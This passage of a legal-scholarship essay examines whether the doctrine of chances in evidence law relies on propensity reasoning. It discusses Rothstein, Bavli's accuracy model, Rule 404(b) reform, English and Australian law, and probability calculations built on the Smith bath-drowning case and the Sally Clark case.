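Smoland's *Keep Calm and Argue the Facts* (2013) had given Utah defence lawyers more cautious advice. He thought the doctrine would probably last for a while because Wigmore, Imwinkelried and many courts had accepted it. He suggested that lawyers show that the doctrine did not fit their facts, or ask the judge to exclude the evidence under Rule 403, rather than attack the doctrine itself.

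### Morris and Rule 403

Andrew Morris had already made the kind of argument Smoland recommends, in a 1998 article on Rule 404(b) that calls the ban on character reasoning "fictitious". He argued that even if jurors can infer guilt from coincidence without considering character, the permitted reasoning is so similar to the forbidden reasoning that nobody can expect them to use one without the other. A judge should therefore often exclude the evidence under Rule 403, whether or not Rothstein is right about the logic.

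Imwinkelried partly agrees. He writes that the line between character evidence and evidence with a genuine non-character use can be "exceedingly thin" in a lay juror's mind. This is one reason he wants courts to enforce the doctrine's conditions strictly.

Morris's objection depends on how jurors think, so unlike Rothstein's, it can be tested empirically. It must also satisfy Rule 403, which favors admission. Under that rule, a court might admit evidence of a long series of very similar deaths but exclude two loosely similar accusations.

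However, only the evidence's value for its permitted purpose counts in favour of admission. If that purpose is to show that one or some of the incidents were deliberate, the evidence may do little to prove the charged event, while the jurors still hear everything that could turn them against the accused. Imwinkelried's reply to Rothstein therefore makes Morris's argument harder to answer.

Rothstein and Coleman also mention a harm outside the courtroom. A person who has been in trouble before may expect the police to round him up as a usual suspect and a jury to presume his guilt from the odds, which gives him less reason to reform.

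### Marshall and the thousand applicants

Marshall (2005), in *The Character of Discrimination Law*, reaches Rothstein's conclusion from a different kind of case, employment discrimination. An employee who sues for intentional discrimination usually has to prove why the employer made a decision. Employers seldom admit to prejudice or leave a record of it, so the employee relies on evidence of how the employer treated other people.

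One of her examples is Bernard Abrams, a 59-year-old vice president whom Lightolier fired after he mishandled a trucking account. His replacement was about forty. Abrams said the real reason was his age, and the trial judge let the jury hear evidence that his supervisor had made remarks about age and mistreated other older employees. Abrams won, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in all relevant respects without mentioning Rule 404.

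Employees also use statistics to show that an employer has hired far fewer people from some group than expected. Marshall compares this to the doctrine of chances, because in both cases the argument is that so many innocent events would be too great a coincidence. She imagines an employer who has rejected a thousand applicants in a row for discriminatory reasons. In theory, this employer could treat the next applicant fairly. Marshall thinks people find that incredible only because they infer a consistent character from the first thousand decisions. Without that inference, they would have no reason to think this employer more likely than any other to discriminate against the next applicant.

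Marshall stipulates that all thousand rejections were discriminatory, which is more than a prosecutor using the doctrine could usually prove. Even so, those rejections alone do not show that the disputed decision was discriminatory. A prosecutor therefore cannot prove the charged crime just by adding other incidents, or by proving beyond question that those incidents were crimes.

Marshall criticizes courts for letting employees prove propensity while calling it motive or intent. She does not conclude that judges should exclude such evidence, because strict enforcement of Rule 404 would leave many victims of discrimination with no way to prove their cases. She calls instead for reform of the law.

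### Plans, motives and circumstances

Marshall's article could also support an objection to Rothstein. She describes three things that can connect a person's earlier acts to a later intention without involving character. One is experience. A man who severely injured his stepson six weeks before beating him to death can hardly say he did not know that such a beating was dangerous. The others are a plan made in advance and a relationship with a particular person, such as a grudge between Wigmore's two hunters. She says the list is not exhaustive. In each case, the inference relies on how people in general think, not on the traits of the accused.

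These connections reveal an ambiguity in Rothstein's claim that guilty people are accused repeatedly only because they "tend" to repeat the crime. Suppose the landlord who sets fires as parts of one insurance fraud decides to burn down three houses and stop. He is more likely than an innocent landlord to have three fires. He has a tendency to repeat if that means only that one person's crimes come in groups, but such a tendency need not be a matter of character. If it means a lasting disposition, he may have none, and then the premise is false. Circumstances can have the same effect as a plan. A bookkeeper whose debts fall due every quarter may steal every quarter until she has paid them off. Rothstein and Coleman allow that how far the doctrine relies on propensity may depend on how one defines the word.

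But a prosecutor does not answer the objection by calling a disposition a plan. Marshall points out that a plan has to come before the acts, and she would require some reason to believe in it beyond the acts themselves. Motive raises a similar problem. A threat of blackmail gives a defendant a motive whatever his character, since almost anyone would want to be rid of a blackmailer, but an employer's "motive" to discriminate is usually just the prejudice itself. Rothstein and Coleman give an example of when the doctrine might apply in a hate-crime trial: a series of killings of African Americans with nothing else in common and little other explanation. A prosecutor would call the connection a racial motive, but by Marshall's reasoning it looks like character.

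In Smith's case none of the alternatives works well. No single grudge covers all three women. Experience does not help either, because Mundy died first, and nothing Smith learned from the deaths of Burnham and Lofty could have affected what he intended in July 1912. He stood to gain money each time, but so do many husbands, and very few of them kill for it. The wills and the visits to doctors suggest that he prepared for each death, but do not show that in 1912 he had already decided to kill women he would marry later. Rothstein's premise is too broad for repeated crimes in general, but it is hard to avoid in the doctrine's most famous case.

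## The view that it is propensity evidence and should be admitted openly

Rothstein does not conclude from his argument about Smith that the judge should have kept the deaths of Burnham and Lofty from the jury. He contends that the propensity the doctrine of chances depends on is not necessarily the kind the rule exists to exclude. He thinks judges who properly understood the rule and its exceptions would often admit the evidence when it was strong, and would exclude it only when it proved little or was extremely prejudicial. He expects the results to resemble those of a technically correct calculation, especially if judges check for prejudice after finding the evidence relevant. He doubts that a large court system whose lawyers, judges and jurors know little about probability could realistically do better.

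The Federal Rules of Evidence do not settle which kinds of propensity they exclude, because they have never defined character (Simon-Kerr 2023, *A New Baseline for Character Evidence*). A judge could confine "character" to broad traits such as dishonesty or violence, and treat a tendency to drown wives for their money as something narrower. But the Oregon Supreme Court counts specific tendencies as character, and it is hard to see why evidence of a narrower tendency would be less prejudicial. A juror who believes that Smith drowns his wives has at least as much reason to want him punished as one who believes only that he is violent.

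Rothstein's contention is more persuasive as a claim about the ban's purpose. If the ban exists to keep out evidence that does more harm than good, its wording may cover very strong propensity evidence that it was not meant to exclude. In that case, judges who admit such evidence are acting sensibly, though the text does not clearly allow it. Two other scholars would change the text.

### An exception for contested intent

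In a 2021 article that Bavli quotes, the evidence scholar Steven Goode argued that Rule 404 probably should not automatically exclude other-acts evidence when intent is "truly a controverted issue", even if the evidence works only through an inference from character. He proposed a "true exception" for such evidence, to apply unless the accused agreed not to contest his state of mind. He objected that, under present law, judges can admit powerful evidence only by engaging in "character-propensity denial".

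Goode's exception suits the driver who says he did not know there were drugs in his car. It fits Smith less well, because he said he had done nothing to Mundy. The dispute was therefore as much about whether he had held her under water as about his intent.

Goode goes further in *The Case For Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* and would abolish the ban in civil cases. He argues that its history and modern justifications mostly concern protecting people accused of crimes. His reform would remove the difficulty Marshall found in discrimination law, because employees could argue openly that a supervisor was prejudiced and acted on that prejudice.

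### Bavli's model of accuracy

Bavli defends an exception that would cover Smith's case, and he bases it on a statistical model of what makes a verdict accurate. The correct judgment, in this model, is the one a court would reach with perfect information about the facts and the law. If many juries could try the same case, their judgments would miss the correct one in two ways. Bias is the gap between the average judgment and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the judgments scatter around their own average. The usual statistical measure of error combines them:

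mean squared error = variance + bias²

Bavli argues that a little bias can be worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance. Suppose the correct award of damages is $100,000. One procedure, repeated four times, produces awards of $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000. The average is correct, so there is no bias, but the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about $79,000. Another procedure produces $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000. Its average is $5,000 too low, but its typical error is only about $6,300.

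Evidence about other events can allow that trade. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers sued for unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Nobody had recorded the times, so the workers offered averages from a sample, such as 18 minutes a day, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the jury to apply them to workers outside the sample. Bavli treats each worker's true time as a draw from the same distribution, with average μ and variance τ². A jury's finding about a particular worker then varies around the true time with variance σ², which is larger when the evidence about that worker is weaker. The jury learns about μ from the sample, and so learns something about each worker.

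Other-acts evidence works the same way. An event counts as 1 if it was a crime by the accused and 0 if it was not. The average μ is then the probability that an event of this kind around the accused was his crime. In Smith's case, the deaths of Burnham and Lofty are two more draws from the distribution that produced Mundy's death. If the jury concludes from them that μ is, say, 0.8, it will think he probably murdered Mundy as well.

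Both the bias and the benefit come from relying on μ, which moves the jury's verdict towards what is usual for the accused. This is the wrong direction whenever he did something unusual.

Bavli says that whether the trade improves accuracy depends on how precise the evidence of other events is and how unpredictable the verdict would be without it. Several well-proved incidents that resemble one another and the charged event are much more useful than one doubtful incident. A jury with the hospital's bills gains little from knowing other patients' medical expenses, but a jury deciding damages for pain has almost nothing else to guide it.

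If accuracy were all that mattered, a judge could weigh these two things in each case under Rule 403. Bavli explains the ban by adding what he calls "policy-disfavored bias", meaning bias to which the law objects for more than its effect on accuracy. Bias based on race is an example, and so is bias against a criminal defendant. He puts bias based on character in the same group, because people prefer to allow that someone with a bad past may have improved, or may have acted differently this time. The law therefore gives bias more weight than variance. One way to write this is

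weighted error = variance + w × bias², with w greater than 1

In the damages example, w would have to be about 250 before the unbiased procedure was preferable. That figure has no legal significance, but it shows that a large enough reduction in variance can outweigh even a strong objection to bias. Bavli thinks that Rule 404 makes sense as a general rule because most character evidence does not reduce variance that much, and that judges evade the rule when it does.

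The model assumes that the events are draws from one distribution, and Bavli asks what justifies a court in treating them that way. In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), a federal appeals court approved damages for 9,541 claims of torture, killing and disappearance under Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, based on a random sample of 137. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million employees rely on a sample, because different managers had made the decisions about them. Events must have more in common than being listed together. Bavli argues that the common factor in the Marcos case was arguably the president's own propensity.

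The events in *Tyson Foods* were connected by the work, which has nothing to do with anyone's character, and a run of house fires might be connected by the wiring. So the model does not specify what connects the events. A court can use it to see how much other events help once there is a connection, but needs other information to determine whether that connection is character.

### Why a run of coincidences is so informative

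Bavli thinks that evidence offered under the doctrine of chances, which he calls objective-chance evidence, improves accuracy more than any other kind of character evidence. It usually concerns something very hard to prove in any other way, such as an employer's prejudice or a drug courier's knowledge. Even in Smith's case, where the dispute was about what he did, the prosecutor had to prove that there had been a crime at all. Without the other deaths, different juries might well have reached different verdicts.

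The evidence also tends to be precise. A prosecutor can argue from coincidence only with several similar events that certainly happened. When a man's previous houses have burned down, nobody disputes the fires. Each is a rare, discrete event that bears on the same question. Evidence of a general reputation for dishonesty has none of these qualities.

This second reason needs a qualification. The fires certainly happened, but the jury needs to know whether the owner started them, and that may be as uncertain for the old fires as for the new one. Similarly, Burnham and Lofty certainly died, but Smith disputed whether each death should count as a 1 or a 0 in the model. The precision has to come from the improbability of so many accidents, and so from the argument about chance itself.

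### A test of chance and two routes to Mundy

In Bavli's account, that argument is a hypothesis test. The jury starts with the null hypothesis that all three drownings were accidents, and rejects it if three such accidents would be improbable enough. The jury revises its belief about μ, which here is Smith's propensity to murder his wives, only after rejecting the null hypothesis. The revised belief makes it more probable that he murdered Mundy.

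Under the doctrine of chances, Bavli says, earlier drownings matter only in combination, and only if the combination is improbable enough, so a single earlier drowning need not count at all. Ordinary character evidence has no such test, and each earlier robbery counts directly towards a belief that the accused is a robber.

The test is attractive as a safeguard because it stops a prosecutor from using one unlucky event against someone. But it is an incomplete description of sound inference, because it leaves out the prior probability that mattered so much with the jar of coins. Bavli uses Bayesian inference for the rest of his model, and the test would need to use it too before anyone could rely on it.

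After the jury rejects the hypothesis that all three deaths were accidents, it still has to reach a conclusion about Mundy's death. Bavli identifies two ways it could do so. It could infer from the series that Smith has a propensity to murder his wives and probably acted on it with Mundy. Or it could reason only that at least one of the three deaths was murder, and assign Mundy's death a one-third share of the resulting increase in probability.

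Unlike Rothstein, Bavli says the evidence can "technically" be relevant without propensity, because of the second route (though on the invented figures, with nothing connecting the deaths, the probability that Smith murdered Mundy did not rise). But he thinks nearly all its force comes from the first route. He imagines an owner whose last five houses burned down, each after he had bought insurance, and who is on trial over a sixth fire. A juror could reason that at least one of the six fires was arson and that it might have been this one. But the far more obvious inference is that the man burns down his houses for the insurance money, and Bavli doubts that any juror could avoid drawing it.

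Like Morris, he concludes that if a prosecutor may use the evidence only by the second route, a judge who took the ban seriously would probably have to exclude it under Rule 403. Imwinkelried's way of separating the doctrine from character reasoning would therefore exclude most of the evidence that makes the doctrine useful.

Bavli moves rather quickly from "design" to "propensity". The owner may have planned a single fraud covering all six houses, and by Marshall's reasoning a plan made in advance is not character. Bavli's conclusion is best supported where, as with Smith, the events themselves are the only sign of such a plan.

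### The exception and the danger that it swallows the ban

Bavli would acknowledge that doctrine-of-chances evidence is character evidence and exempt it from Rule 404, leaving judges to weigh it only under Rule 403. He wants that balancing to be rigorous and to give heavy weight to the law's aversion to character-based bias, but he does not propose a new test. *Character Assassination* proposes keeping the ban and admitting a criminal defendant's other acts, when offered for a permitted purpose, only if their probative value outweighs the unfair prejudice. Because Rule 403 favours admission, this test would protect the accused better than Bavli's, and his model would allow a legislature to combine it with his exception.

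He argues that openness would also strengthen the rest of the ban. A judge who wants to admit the drownings now has to say either that they are not character evidence or that "lack of accident" is an exception. Later courts then cite the ruling in ordinary drug or fraud cases that involve no striking coincidence. With a defined exception, judges would not need such reasoning and could apply the ban strictly everywhere else.

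Bavli himself raises the worry that prosecutors would describe everything as coincidence. He gives the example of a man on trial for robbery whom the police have also suspected of several other robberies. The prosecutor argues that an innocent person would be unlikely to come under suspicion so often, so the defendant must have committed at least one of the robberies, and therefore probably this one.

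Bavli replies that a judge should ask whether chance is really in dispute. In the robbery case, everyone agrees that someone robbed the victim on purpose, and the only question is who. In Smith's case, the question was whether the drowning was an accident or Smith planned it. Bavli suggests testing a claim of coincidence by imagining overwhelming proof that the accused committed the other acts. In the robbery case, there would then be no coincidence left to explain, only the argument that the accused has robbed before. Smith's jury would still have to decide whether the drowning was an accident.

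This separates the cases by what the parties dispute, but not by how the jury reasons. A jury certain that Smith had drowned Burnham and Lofty would also have only the argument that he had done it before. This is not necessarily a problem for Bavli, who accepts that both arguments rely on propensity. But it means that the limits of his exception depend on the kind of issue in dispute, and accident, intent and knowledge are disputed in a great many trials.

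Bavli's line would still exclude a good deal of evidence. The man who said he was not the driver of the car full of cocaine disputed only his identity, so his ten-year-old conviction would stay out. The identifications by the five motorcycle owners would apparently stay out too, though Imwinkelried's version of the doctrine would admit them. On the admissible side, Bavli gives five earlier arrests for drug trafficking as an example of evidence that seems central to proving what a driver knew. But an arrest is not proof of trafficking, and police who know a man's record may be more likely to stop him again. Bavli gives no figure for how many incidents there must be or how improbable they must be together, so a lenient court could let the exception cover most of the drug cases he criticises.

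Bavli also answers by comparing his proposal with current law. In *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias* (2023), he writes that existing exceptions "have all but swallowed the rule". If so, even an imperfect exception may be an improvement. The article describes another danger of character evidence, that jurors who know little about the accused fill the gaps with stereotypes about people of his race or class. Bavli expects less of this when the evidence is a precise answer to a question about chance. That expectation comes from his model, not an experiment, and is in tension with his view that jurors will inevitably think about the propensity of a man whose houses have repeatedly burned down.

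### The Advisory Committee's response

In *Correcting Federal Rule of Evidence 404*, Bavli (2024) asks the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules to amend Rule 404(b)(2) so that it clearly permits other-acts evidence only when no step in its relevance relies on character. A limited exception for the doctrine of chances is now a secondary proposal, which the committee could reject while adopting the main amendment. On his own analysis, adopting the main amendment alone would leave only the weak second route for the evidence in Smith's case.

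The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had already refused something similar. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2019), it explained that requiring a propensity-free chain of inferences would add substantial complexity and overlook proper uses of other acts, such as the doctrine of chances. This comes close to Rothstein's second contention, because the committee accepted that the doctrine involves propensity and still regarded its use as legitimate. Bavli took similar words in an earlier report as a sign that courts could adopt his exception without waiting for an amendment.

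Bavli proposed amending the rule at the committee's symposium in autumn 2023. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2024), the members set his proposal aside until they could see how the 2020 notice requirement was working. They returned to it in November 2024 and shelved any amendment. Judge Jesse Furman, who chaired the committee, gave the reasons in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024). He wrote that some courts might have admitted propensity evidence, but that other rulings Bavli criticised were proper applications of the rule. He added that the Department of Justice, having compromised in 2020, would strongly oppose another change.

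Bavli has since tried to show that the notice requirement has failed. *Trial by Character* (Bavli, 2026) reports a review of cases in which as many as 40 to 48 per cent of admissions under Rule 404(b) were misapplications that let in character evidence. The figure is worrying, but it depends on which rulings are taken to have relied on character, which he and the committee disagree about. Someone who shared Imwinkelried's view of the doctrine of chances might classify the rulings differently.

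### England and Australia

Legislatures elsewhere have gone further than Bavli proposes. England's Criminal Justice Act 2003 abolished the common-law rules on evidence of bad character in criminal trials and replaced them with seven "gateways" for admitting it. The main one admits evidence relevant to an important matter in issue between the defendant and the prosecution. The Act expressly says that such matters include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged, unless the propensity would make guilt no more likely. If the defendant objects, the judge must exclude the evidence when admitting it would make the trial too unfair.

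The change is clearest in *R v Chopra* (2006), where a dentist was accused of indecently touching three teenage patients on separate occasions. The Court of Appeal held that the jury could use each patient's evidence when deciding whether the others were telling the truth, because together their accounts could establish a propensity to molest patients. Lord Cross had reasoned about similar accusations in terms of coincidence in *Boardman*, thirty years earlier.

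So an English prosecutor does not need the doctrine of chances to get such evidence admitted, but judges still need to distinguish propensity from coincidence when they direct the jury. Jurors must be sure that the defendant has a propensity before they reason from it. If they reason from coincidence instead, they can consider several accusations together before they are sure that any of them is true, provided that the accusers are independent. A prosecutor today could offer the deaths of Burnham and Lofty on either basis, but the judge would have to explain to the jury which kind of reasoning it was using.

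Australia's uniform evidence law, which applies in the federal courts and most of the states and territories, has separate sections for the two kinds of reasoning. Section 97 covers evidence that a person has a tendency to act in a particular way, while section 98 covers evidence of two or more events that, given their similarities, are unlikely to have happened by coincidence. A party relying on either section must normally give notice, and the evidence must have "significant probative value". In a criminal trial, the prosecution must also meet the test in section 101, which originally required the probative value of the evidence to substantially outweigh its prejudicial effect.

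New South Wales relaxed this scheme through amendments adopted in 2020. The value of the evidence now only has to outweigh the danger of unfair prejudice. In trials for sexual offences against children, courts presume that evidence of the defendant's sexual interest in children has significant probative value. The amendments also stop judges from considering possible collusion when they assess the value of the evidence, so the High Court's older rule on that point no longer applies in the state.

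The leading case on tendency is *Hughes v The Queen* (2017). Robert Hughes, a television actor, was on trial for sexual offences against five girls. The prosecutor argued that he had a sexual interest in girls under sixteen and a tendency to act on it even when other adults were close by. The incidents differed considerably, and Hughes argued that they therefore could not prove a tendency that mattered. The High Court disagreed by four votes to three, holding that tendency evidence does not have to show a close similarity between the acts if it makes the charged offence significantly more likely.

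Coincidence evidence under section 98 depends on similarities between events that make coincidence improbable, so an Australian prosecutor with a varied set of incidents may do better by arguing propensity openly. Prosecutors also gain little by calling propensity evidence coincidence evidence, since both face the same tests of probative value and prejudice. Australian lawyers still have to distinguish the two, because a jury may not use evidence admitted only to disprove coincidence as proof of a tendency. In Australia, then, the distinction determines how the jury may use the evidence, whereas under Rule 404(b) it can determine whether the jury hears it at all.

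### Rules 413 to 415

The United States has a more limited experiment. In 1994 Congress enacted Rules 413 and 414, which let federal prosecutors in trials for sexual assault or child molestation use evidence that the defendant committed other such offences on any matter to which it is relevant. Rule 415 does the same for civil claims. *Character Assassination* recounts that the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, unsuccessfully urged Congress to reconsider. States prosecute most rapes and child abuse, so outside the military nearly all the federal cases on Rules 413 and 414 come from Indian country.

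Bavli suggests his model arguably explains these exceptions too, but it does so only in part. Sexual offences often leave little evidence apart from the accounts of the two people involved, so a verdict may be hard to predict without evidence of other acts. But Rule 413 covers even a single earlier assault quite unlike the one charged, while his model requires multiple similar acts.

The leading case is *United States v. Guardia* (1998), which Bavli cites on how to balance probative value and prejudice. Two patients accused a gynaecologist at an air force base in New Mexico of touching them sexually during examinations, and the prosecutor wanted four more patients to testify under Rule 413. The federal appeals court held that Rule 403 still applies to such evidence, and it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the four. Their testimony would have turned a trial about two examinations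 into a trial about six, with expert evidence on whether each was medically proper. The prosecutor could argue openly from propensity, but the testimony was excluded because of the older concern about trials within a trial.

These rules make the distinction unnecessary only for the offences they cover, and murder is not one of them. A federal prosecutor with a case like Smith's would still have to persuade the judge under Rule 404(b) that evidence of the other two drownings was not offered to prove the defendant's character.

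## Does the calculation need a tendency to repeat?

Part of the disagreement about Smith is mathematical. Given assumptions about how often wives drown by accident and how often husbands kill them, we can calculate the probability that Smith murdered Mundy, then recalculate it without the assumption about propensity. The figures below are invented because nobody knows the real ones, so only the effect of changing a single assumption matters.

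The most important assumption is about shared causes, meaning anything that makes several events more likely to have the same explanation. A shared cause may be a trait, but it may also be a plan, a motive, an illness or a faulty appliance.

### Deaths with nothing in common

Take first the earlier assumption that 1 per cent of bath deaths are deliberate and that nothing connects them, and suppose that the jury knows this rate. After three deaths, the probability that at least one was deliberate is

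1 − 0.99³ = 2.97 per cent

A doctor may attend 300 deaths, far more than the number of wives any husband loses. If each of those deaths also had a 1 per cent probability of being deliberate, the probability that at least one was deliberate would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, but the probability for any particular death would still be 1 per cent. The probability of at least one is high only because there are so many deaths, and it would be the same for any other doctor with as many.

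Bavli suggested that a jury could apply the result for the series to Mundy's death by giving that death one-third of the increased probability. One-third of 2.97 per cent is 0.99 per cent, which is the 1 per cent the jury started with, less a tiny amount because more than one of the deaths might be deliberate. So when nothing connects the deaths, this method adds nothing. With 300 deaths, equal shares would be about 0.3 per cent each, which is too low because one would expect about three deliberate deaths among the 300, and these are counted only once in the probability of "at least one".

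This matters only because courts convict people of specific crimes. In *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases* (2009), Harel and Porat discuss whether courts should also convict people of unspecified ones. In their example, a defendant is charged with pickpocketing and, in an unrelated case, with rape. The probability that he committed each crime is 0.9, and a conviction requires 0.95. Under existing law, a court would acquit him of both, although the probability that he committed at least one is 0.99.

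Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, give a purer example. A man has certainly committed exactly one of three alleged offences, but nothing indicates which. A court would convict him under any standard of proof if it asked only whether he had committed some offence, but it would acquit him if it considered each accusation separately, even if it required only that guilt be more likely than not.

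Real courts consider accusations separately. As *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* points out, litigation starts with a specified act, and the court then decides whether the defendant committed it. One reason for this is that if a court added up the probabilities for the doctor with 300 patients, it could convict him because he has a large practice.

### A rare kind of husband

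Now suppose that one husband in a million marries women to kill them for money, and that nobody can tell by looking which husbands these are. In each marriage, such a husband has a 1 in 2 chance of drowning his wife in the bath. Other husbands never kill, but in each of their marriages the wife has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drowning in the bath by accident. A drowning is then 5,000 times as probable if the husband is a killer, so each drowning multiplies the odds that he is one by 5,000. The table also gives the results if only one husband in 100 million is a killer.

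| Wives drowned | Probability he is a killer, if one husband in a million is | If one in 100 million is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 96% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

If Smith is a killer, then Mundy's death was almost certainly murder, so the table also gives the probability that he murdered her. After two drownings, that probability depends heavily on how rare we assume such men are, but after a third it depends very little on that assumption.

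The result depends on the murders being concentrated among a few men. If the same number of murders were spread evenly, every husband would have a 1 in 2 million chance of drowning his wife in each marriage. The probability that a single drowning was murder would still be 0.5 per cent, because as many wives would die by murder and by accident as before. But when three of a man's wives had drowned, the probability for each death would also be 0.5 per cent. The whole rise from 0.5 to 99.999 per cent comes from the assumption that a man who drowns one wife is much more likely than other men to drown another.

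We can also test what the other deaths contribute by imagining that the jury already knows which kind of husband Smith is. If he is a killer, Mundy's death was almost certainly murder, whether or not Burnham and Lofty drowned. If he is not, it was an accident. The other two deaths add nothing in either case, so in this model they bear on Mundy's death only by showing what kind of man Smith is, as Rothstein argues.

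The tendency does not have to be strong. Even if a killer drowns only one wife in ten, each drowning multiplies the odds that Smith is a killer by 1,000, and three drownings still raise the probability to 99.9 per cent. So the doctrine can rely on propensity without assuming the unvarying trait that Imwinkelried accuses critics of reading into it.

A careful jury would also count the wives who lived. Smith went through marriage ceremonies with eight women, and five of them did not drown. If a killer drowns half his wives, each survivor roughly halves the odds that he is one. Five survivors reduce the odds from 125,000 to 1 to about 3,900 to 1, which is still overwhelming. But if only two of the eight had drowned, the probability that he was a killer would be 28 per cent, not the 96 per cent in the table. A prosecutor who listed the deaths without saying how many marriages there had been could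 badly mislead a jury.

### From the kind of man to the particular death

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, would object to inferring that Smith killed Mundy from his being a killer. They distinguish the generic hypothesis that someone commits a type of crime at some time from the specific hypothesis that he committed the crime in question. A profile, in their sense, is a set of stable characteristics such as age or criminal record. They argue that a profile may strongly support the generic hypothesis while its value for the specific one is unknown.

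Di Bello and colleagues use burglary as an example. Suppose people with earlier convictions commit 80 per cent of burglaries but make up 1 per cent of the population. A conviction is then about 80 times as common among burglars as among other people. Multiplying the odds that a suspect with a conviction committed a particular burglary by 80 assumes that this ratio holds for that burglary, but the ratio can differ between kinds of burglary. In a second set of invented figures, people with convictions commit 40 per cent of daytime burglaries in wealthy areas and 95 per cent of night-time burglaries in poor areas, and the average over four kinds of burglary is about 74 per cent. Di Bello and colleagues say that a court has no right to assume that the average fits the burglary it is considering.

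This is a good reason not to trust the figure of 80, but the conviction is still relevant. Even in wealthy areas by day, where the share is lowest, convictions are about 40 times as common among the burglars as in the general population. On their own figures, the conviction would be strong evidence in all four settings, though a court would not know exactly how strong.

Their objection has more force when the charged event is unlike the others. If Mundy had died in a fall from a cliff, a jury could not assume that a man who drowned half his wives had the same chance of pushing one off a cliff. In fact, she drowned in a bath, soon after making a will in Smith's favour and seeing a doctor with him, as Burnham and Lofty did. Similarity makes the series harder to explain as coincidence, which is why Imwinkelried requires it. It also makes it more reasonable to apply a tendency inferred from the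 series to the charged event.

### An innocent explanation that also repeats

So far the choice has been between a killer and three separate accidents. Suppose instead that one household in 100,000 has a hidden fault, such as a water heater that leaks fumes into the bathroom, and that each wife in such a household has a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the bath. As before, one husband in a million is a killer.

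| Wives drowned | Killer | Household fault | Separate accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | less than 0.001% |

After three deaths, a jury could rule out coincidence and still have a 7 per cent doubt about murder. Almost all of that doubt comes from the possibility of a faulty heater, so evidence about the heater would be more useful than any further calculation about accidents. Smith's wives died in three different towns, so no single heater could have killed them all, but if the deaths had all happened in one family's house, an engineer would need to examine the heater.

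More deaths strengthen the case against a husband here only because the killer causes death more often than the fault does. If the fault, like the killer, gave each wife a 1 in 2 chance of dying, then once coincidence was ruled out, the probability of murder would remain about 9 per cent however many more wives died.

The Sally Clark case shows how much this can matter. Two of her baby sons died within a few weeks of birth, in 1996 and 1998. At her trial for murdering them, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of sudden infant death syndrome in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He multiplied this by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The jury convicted her, but an appeal court later reversed the conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains that the multiplication is valid only if the deaths were independent, and that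 genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to the syndrome. If, to use an invented figure, a family that had lost one baby this way had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the next, the probability of two deaths would be about 1 in 850,000, some 85 times Meadow's figure.

Even the corrected number would not be the probability that Clark was innocent. A jury would still have to compare it with the probability that a mother kills two of her babies, which is also very small.

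### Accusers instead of deaths

When the other incidents are accusations, a connection between the true ones would have the opposite effect from a connection between the false ones.

Suppose one man in a hundred assaults women he works with. If a particular man is one of them, each of two female colleagues has a 1 in 10 chance of being assaulted by him and reporting it. Whether or not he is, each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing him falsely. If one colleague accuses him, the probability that she is telling the truth is 50 per cent. If the other also accuses him, the probability that the first is telling the truth rises to 98 per cent.

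If there is no hidden kind of man, and every man has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a true accusation from each colleague, one accusation is again 50 per cent likely to be true. With two accusations, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is true, but the first is still only 50 per cent likely to be true. The second accusation makes the first more likely to be true only if a man who assaulted one of the women is more likely to have assaulted the other.

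Suppose the hidden kind of man is back in the calculation, but a false accusation now encourages others, through collusion or publicity, so a second false one follows 1 time in 10 instead of 1 time in 1,000. The probability that the first accusation is true then falls from 98 per cent back to 50 per cent. The second woman's account adds nothing, because on these figures a false accusation makes another about as likely as a true one does. To rely on the second accusation, a court therefore needs false accusations to be independent of each other and true ones to be connected.

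One true accusation can even make another less likely. Pei and Strulovici model an employer who has two chances to commit an offence, each in front of a different witness. The punishment is severe, and a judge convicts him if it is sufficiently probable that he committed at least one offence, no matter which. In their results, he is convicted only when both witnesses accuse him, so a calculating employer commits at most one offence. A witness who has seen an offence therefore has reason to think that the other has not. She becomes less willing to report because she fears being the only accuser and facing retaliation, and reports become less informative.

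They then add hidden types, a "virtuous" employer who gains nothing from offending and an "opportunistic" one who does. The correlation between what the witnesses see remains negative. This is a theoretical result about people who anticipate a court's rule and act on it, which many offenders do not do. But it shows that bad character alone does not make one crime evidence of another. The accused must also be the sort of person who repeats the crime, an easily overlooked assumption that Rothstein's argument requires.

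The calculation partly supports the English rule that jurors reasoning from coincidence can consider several accusations together before they are sure of any. A juror does not first have to decide that the man assaults his colleagues, because that probability and the probability that each woman is telling the truth rise together. But the man's tendency still connects the two women's accounts, so it would be a mistake to tell jurors that coincidence reasoning does not depend on it. *Recognising propensity* (Redmayne, 2011) examined how English law distinguishes propensity from coincidence and found misunderstandings, some of which could make convictions unsafe.

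### Connections that do not depend on the accused's past character

Deaths can be connected in a way that has nothing to do with the accused, through the jury's uncertainty about the murder rate. In the model with unconnected deaths, the jury knew that 1 per cent of bath deaths were deliberate. Suppose instead that it thinks rates of 1 per cent and 20 per cent are equally likely. The probability that Mundy was murdered is then the average, 10.5 per cent. If the jury learns that two other women who drowned in the bath were certainly murdered, it should conclude that the rate is almost certainly 20 per cent, which raises the probability for Mundy to about 20 per cent.

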